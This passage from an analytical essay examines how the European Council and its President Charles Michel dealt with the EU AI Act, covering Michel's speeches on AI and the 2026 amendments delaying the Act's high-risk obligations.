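In its *Conclusions* of 23 October 2025, the European Council called on the Commission to bring forward "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules. It also asked the Commission to "remain ambitious" in its upcoming proposals on AI development and cloud computing. The Commission proposed amending the AI Act four weeks later.

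By then, however, the Commission was already preparing it. CENTR's *EU policy update October 2025* (2025), from the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, describes the leaders as supporting the "upcoming" digital package. The leaders did not need to debate the text on simplification at length because governments had agreed it before the summit, according to Agence Europe's *EU leaders call for simplification efforts to be stepped up*. As in 2020, they gave political support to something the Commission had already planned.

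Governments again did the detailed bargaining in the Council of the EU. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* that in January 2026 France looked for allies to separate the urgent delay from the other amendments, to allow time for deeper changes, but met with scepticism. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, France was also the only government to explicitly support the Commission's plan to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. Most governments wanted to keep the requirement in a simpler form, and the final law kept it.

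The ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the Council of the EU reached a deal with Parliament on 7 May. Ministers adopted the law on 29 June. The law delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

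The leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI four and a half months later, at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) reported that the European Council called this the leaders' first dedicated strategic discussion on AI. They had touched on AI in October 2020 as part of a wider debate on digital policy, but by this account they held no comparable discussion during Michel's five years as president, even while the Act was being negotiated.

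Costa chose AI as the focus of the Dublin meeting, which shows that a President of the European Council can bring the subject before the leaders even without power over the legislation. The invited speakers included Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which had lobbied the French government over the Act in 2023. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed investment, dependence on foreign technology and AI safety, and that Costa said the EU would return to the issue in February 2027.

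## What Michel said about AI and the Act

Michel usually mentioned AI in speeches about other subjects, such as data, industrial policy or the state of the world. He wanted AI to respect privacy and democratic freedoms, and he wanted European companies to build it. He said much less about the AI Act.

### Rules and European companies, 2020 and 2021

In February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the Act, Michel spoke at an online event held by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. His speech, *Digital sovereignty is central to European strategic autonomy* (2021), was mainly about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. He said Europeans promoted a "human-centric, ethics-based approach" to digital development, between "an unregulated model" and "a state-controlled model". He named China as a state that abused personal data to control its citizens.

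Michel counted the EU's regulatory power among its strengths. He cited the "Brussels effect", in which EU standards spread abroad because foreign companies want access to the EU's market. His examples were the General Data Protection Regulation and the proposed Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, and he praised EU competition policy. He did not mention a law on AI, or the leaders' request four months earlier for a definition of high-risk systems. The Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, which may explain the omission, but its White Paper had set out the plan a year before, and an audience of technology companies would have been interested.

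He then said the EU was good at "regulating our playground", "but that's not enough." He wanted European companies to grow into global leaders, helped by faster networks and a doubling of Europe's 10% share of world chip production. DIGITALEUROPE's *At Masters of Digital, President Michel outlined his vision* (2021) also quotes him on the need to "cooperate actively with the private sector", a line missing from the published text. Given these views, he had little reason to resist when the leaders called for an "innovation-friendly" AI framework that October, though his own draft had not used the term.

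Michel had drawn the same contrast more bluntly in the week of the October 2020 summit. In *The Digital in a fractious world*, a speech to a telecommunications forum, he set Europe's approach against an American model of "business above all" and a Chinese "authoritarian model". He argued that European values would help business, because "safe, ethical and trustworthy" AI would give companies a competitive edge. The draft conclusions, which governments had received about a week earlier, called for "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI. The Commission's expert group had already published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, so the similarity does not show that the phrase came from Michel.

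In the same speech, Michel made his most specific objection to a use of AI, saying it was "not acceptable" for insurance companies to use AI and people's individual data to select clients and increase profits. The final Act does allow insurers to use AI to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, provided they meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

Michel also told the forum that the leaders would ask the Commission that week for a "Digital Compass" of targets for 2030 and a European electronic identity, to which he attached "great importance". He did not mention the definition of high-risk AI. In his *Remarks by President Charles Michel after the Special European Council meeting* (2020), he called the digital conclusions "a very strong signal" and thanked the Commission for its work on them with the member states, but did not mention AI. If the definition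 had been a personal priority, he would probably have raised it on one of these occasions.

*The European way* (2021), a collection of Michel's speeches from that year, includes two more texts that mention AI. On 22 February, he told members of the European and national parliaments that AI and supercomputers were making data the century's most important resource. He said people had over-exploited nature and should not make the same mistake with data. In a text on digital and transport links with other countries, he argued that people should know how algorithms, with or without AI, determined what they saw on social networks. "Citizens must be in control, not Big Brother," he wrote. The book opens with eight "defining moments" of his year, which do not include the Commission's proposal of the AI Act.

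### Michel's account of the Act in Tallinn

Michel mentioned the Act in his speech *EU's Digital Revolution*, given at a digital summit in Tallinn, Estonia, on 7 September 2021. He listed it as one of five major proposals "on the table", along with the Data Governance Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the electronic identity bill. He said that "legislators, Council, and Parliament" were discussing them, and that the European Council would give "fresh impetus" to this work in October.

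Michel described the procedure accurately, leaving the law to the two institutions that could pass it and claiming for the leaders only the "impetus" that the treaty assigns to them. The Agence Europe reporter Mangin wrote in *Charles Michel and Valdis Dombrovskis highlight EU's digital priorities in Tallinn* that the leaders would discuss the texts themselves, which suggests a closer examination than Michel had promised. The leaders later called for rapid progress on AI in a list of digital initiatives.

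As President, Michel could put the subject on the agenda and in the draft conclusions, so his announcement was more than a guess, but he could not promise what the leaders would agree on. He did not say in Tallinn which AI systems the Act should ban, how it should define high-risk systems or how much freedom it should give the police. Governments were then forming their positions on these questions.

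### Reactions to the deal of December 2023

On 7 December 2023, the second day of the last trilogue on the Act, Michel and von der Leyen were in Beijing to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the European Union's *24th EU-China Summit* (2023).

The main accounts of Michel's work that month contain no reaction to the deal. Agence Europe's *Charles Michel calls for EU to bring a voice* reported that he spoke about the war in Gaza when the leaders' summit ended on 15 December. The agency's *Europe Daily Bulletin No. 13315* (2023) covered the summit under headings that included the EU budget, defence, migration and Turkey. The European Council's *2023 in images* (2023), a review of Michel's year, quotes him on enlargement, Ukraine, climate finance, industry and defence, but not on AI. These accounts are selective, and Michel may have commented on the Act online or in answer to a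 journalist's question. They do not show whether he welcomed or disliked the deal.

Von der Leyen, Breton and the Spanish negotiator all welcomed it within hours, and each claimed a different part of the credit.

In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement* (2023), von der Leyen recalled that the Act was a commitment in her political guidelines and said "we delivered". The Commission had delivered the proposal but could not pass the law alone, which she acknowledged by welcoming an agreement "by the European Parliament and the Council".

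Breton made the most personal claim, writing in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023) that he had "embarked on a mission" when he joined the Commission in 2019 and had promoted the risk-based approach. He played a real part in the law as internal market commissioner, and he announced that his own services would include a new AI Office to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. But the Commission decides collectively, and Vestager had also spoken for it on high-risk AI. Breton did credit Parliament and the 27 member states with their share.

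Michel's account of the opposition was less complete. He blamed companies "backed by non-EU countries" for trying to discourage the EU from regulating, but in the last weeks the most serious resistance had come from three EU governments, including France's. He also wrote that the long final session showed the commitment of "EU leaders". In Brussels, that phrase normally means the members of the European Council, who had not taken part.

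Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, spoke for the negotiators, as Spain had negotiated on the Council's behalf. In the Council of the EU's (2023) press release of 9 December, she called the deal "a historical achievement" and said that "we managed to keep an extremely delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. Parliament's negotiator, Brando Benifei, thanked "the European Parliament's resilience".

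A week later, von der Leyen stood beside Michel and Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, at the press conference after the summit. In her *Opening remarks by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* (2023), she presented the AI Act as an achievement of the Spanish presidency, one of more than 50 political agreements she counted in six months. Sánchez was also a member of the European Council, but she was thanking him as head of the government that had chaired the Council of the EU. She gave the European Council no credit for the Act.

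### What a welcome from Michel would have meant

If Michel had welcomed the deal in his own name, he would not have bound the leaders to support it. Only agreed conclusions commit the European Council, and only politically. His praise would not have required any government to approve the Act, or Parliament or the Council of the EU to change its text.

A welcome in the European Council's conclusions would have carried more weight. *European Council meeting (14 and 15 December 2023)* (Council of the European Union, 2023) contains the draft conclusions that Michel had prepared with Sánchez and von der Leyen. It is dated 12 December, three days after the deal, so they had time to propose a sentence on it. Governments could still legally have rejected the Act after such a welcome, but France, which held out until February, would have struggled to explain why its ambassador opposed a deal that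 its president had just endorsed.

Such a sentence would have been hard to agree on because Macron had criticised the deal the day before the draft went out. There is no evidence that anybody proposed it. Even a personal statement could have caused difficulties for Michel, whose job was to bring all the leaders, including Macron, to consensus.

### AI at the UN, the G7 and the G20

Michel spoke more directly about AI at the United Nations. He did not mention it in his address to the General Assembly in September 2021, but his speech of 21 September 2023, *Rétablissons la confiance*, included one sentence on it. He said that AI, especially in the military field, was becoming an area of geopolitical competition, like the nuclear arms race of the previous century. He did not mention the AI Act, which was then in trilogue.

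Michel also discussed AI in his last General Assembly address as President, on 26 September 2024. The French text, the European Union's *Discours UNGA* (2024), is a working draft that still contains an editor's query, so he may not have delivered every word. In it, he called AI an extraordinary engine of progress, provided it served humanity and freedom. He warned of a world that reduced people to their data and made them targets for advertising, surveillance and manipulation. He again compared the abuse of data to the abuse of natural resources.

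The UN's regional information centre (UNRIC) quoted the central passage in English in *“A Third World War is possible”, says Charles Michel*. Michel described data and AI as "instruments of power" that could serve to dominate others economically and politically, and that had now become "weapons of war" too. He wanted the world to "manage this progress on a global scale" and supported the UN Secretary-General's efforts to do so. The draft uses the French verb *encadrer*, which is stronger than "manage" and implies setting rules or limits. It also calls for fair rules for technological competition and for dialogue with countries that disagree with the EU, particularly China.

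The AI Act had entered into force eight weeks earlier, but the draft does not mention it, even as an example of such rules. A year later, in September 2025, Michel's successor, António Costa, told the UN Security Council that international rules on AI should be as ambitious as the Act, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*.

The same timeline lists many joint commitments on AI from Michel's years in office. In September 2023, G20 leaders agreed to pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory approach" that also took account of the risks. The EU and the United States committed to "human-centric" AI that October, and in June 2024 G7 leaders announced an action plan for AI in the workplace. These texts contain what all the participants could accept, so they are poor evidence of Michel's own opinions. The words his office quoted from the 2023 G20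 summit were about cooperation, multilateralism and fairness.

Von der Leyen was more prominent than Michel on AI at the G7. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, she called for "guardrails" and for AI systems that were "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory" (European Commission, 2023). That October, she also endorsed the G7 leaders' statement on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers (European Commission, *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles*, 2023). This fits the division of powers, since the Commission handled product regulation both within the EU and abroad. Military competition, which Michel raised at the UN, was part of his field, foreign and security policy.

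### The risks he named

In these speeches, Michel warned about dependence on foreign technology, commercial misuse of personal data, surveillance, political and economic domination, and war. In 2020 and 2021 he talked most about dependence, though more often on foreign chips, networks and data storage than on foreign AI. By 2023 and 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he spoke of AI as a weapon.

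Michel did not speak of people losing control over advanced AI, though other speakers at the same UN debate in 2023 did, as the transcripts in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* show. The British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, warned of "losing control of the machines themselves", and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that self-taught machines might eventually control humans. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, feared that generative AI could lead to "more danger than we can control".

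Michel compared AI with nuclear weapons to describe a race between states. When he said in 2021 that citizens must be "in control", he meant control over their personal data and over what algorithms showed them. In his two UN addresses, he did not discuss the most powerful general-purpose models, whose regulation caused the hardest dispute over the Act.
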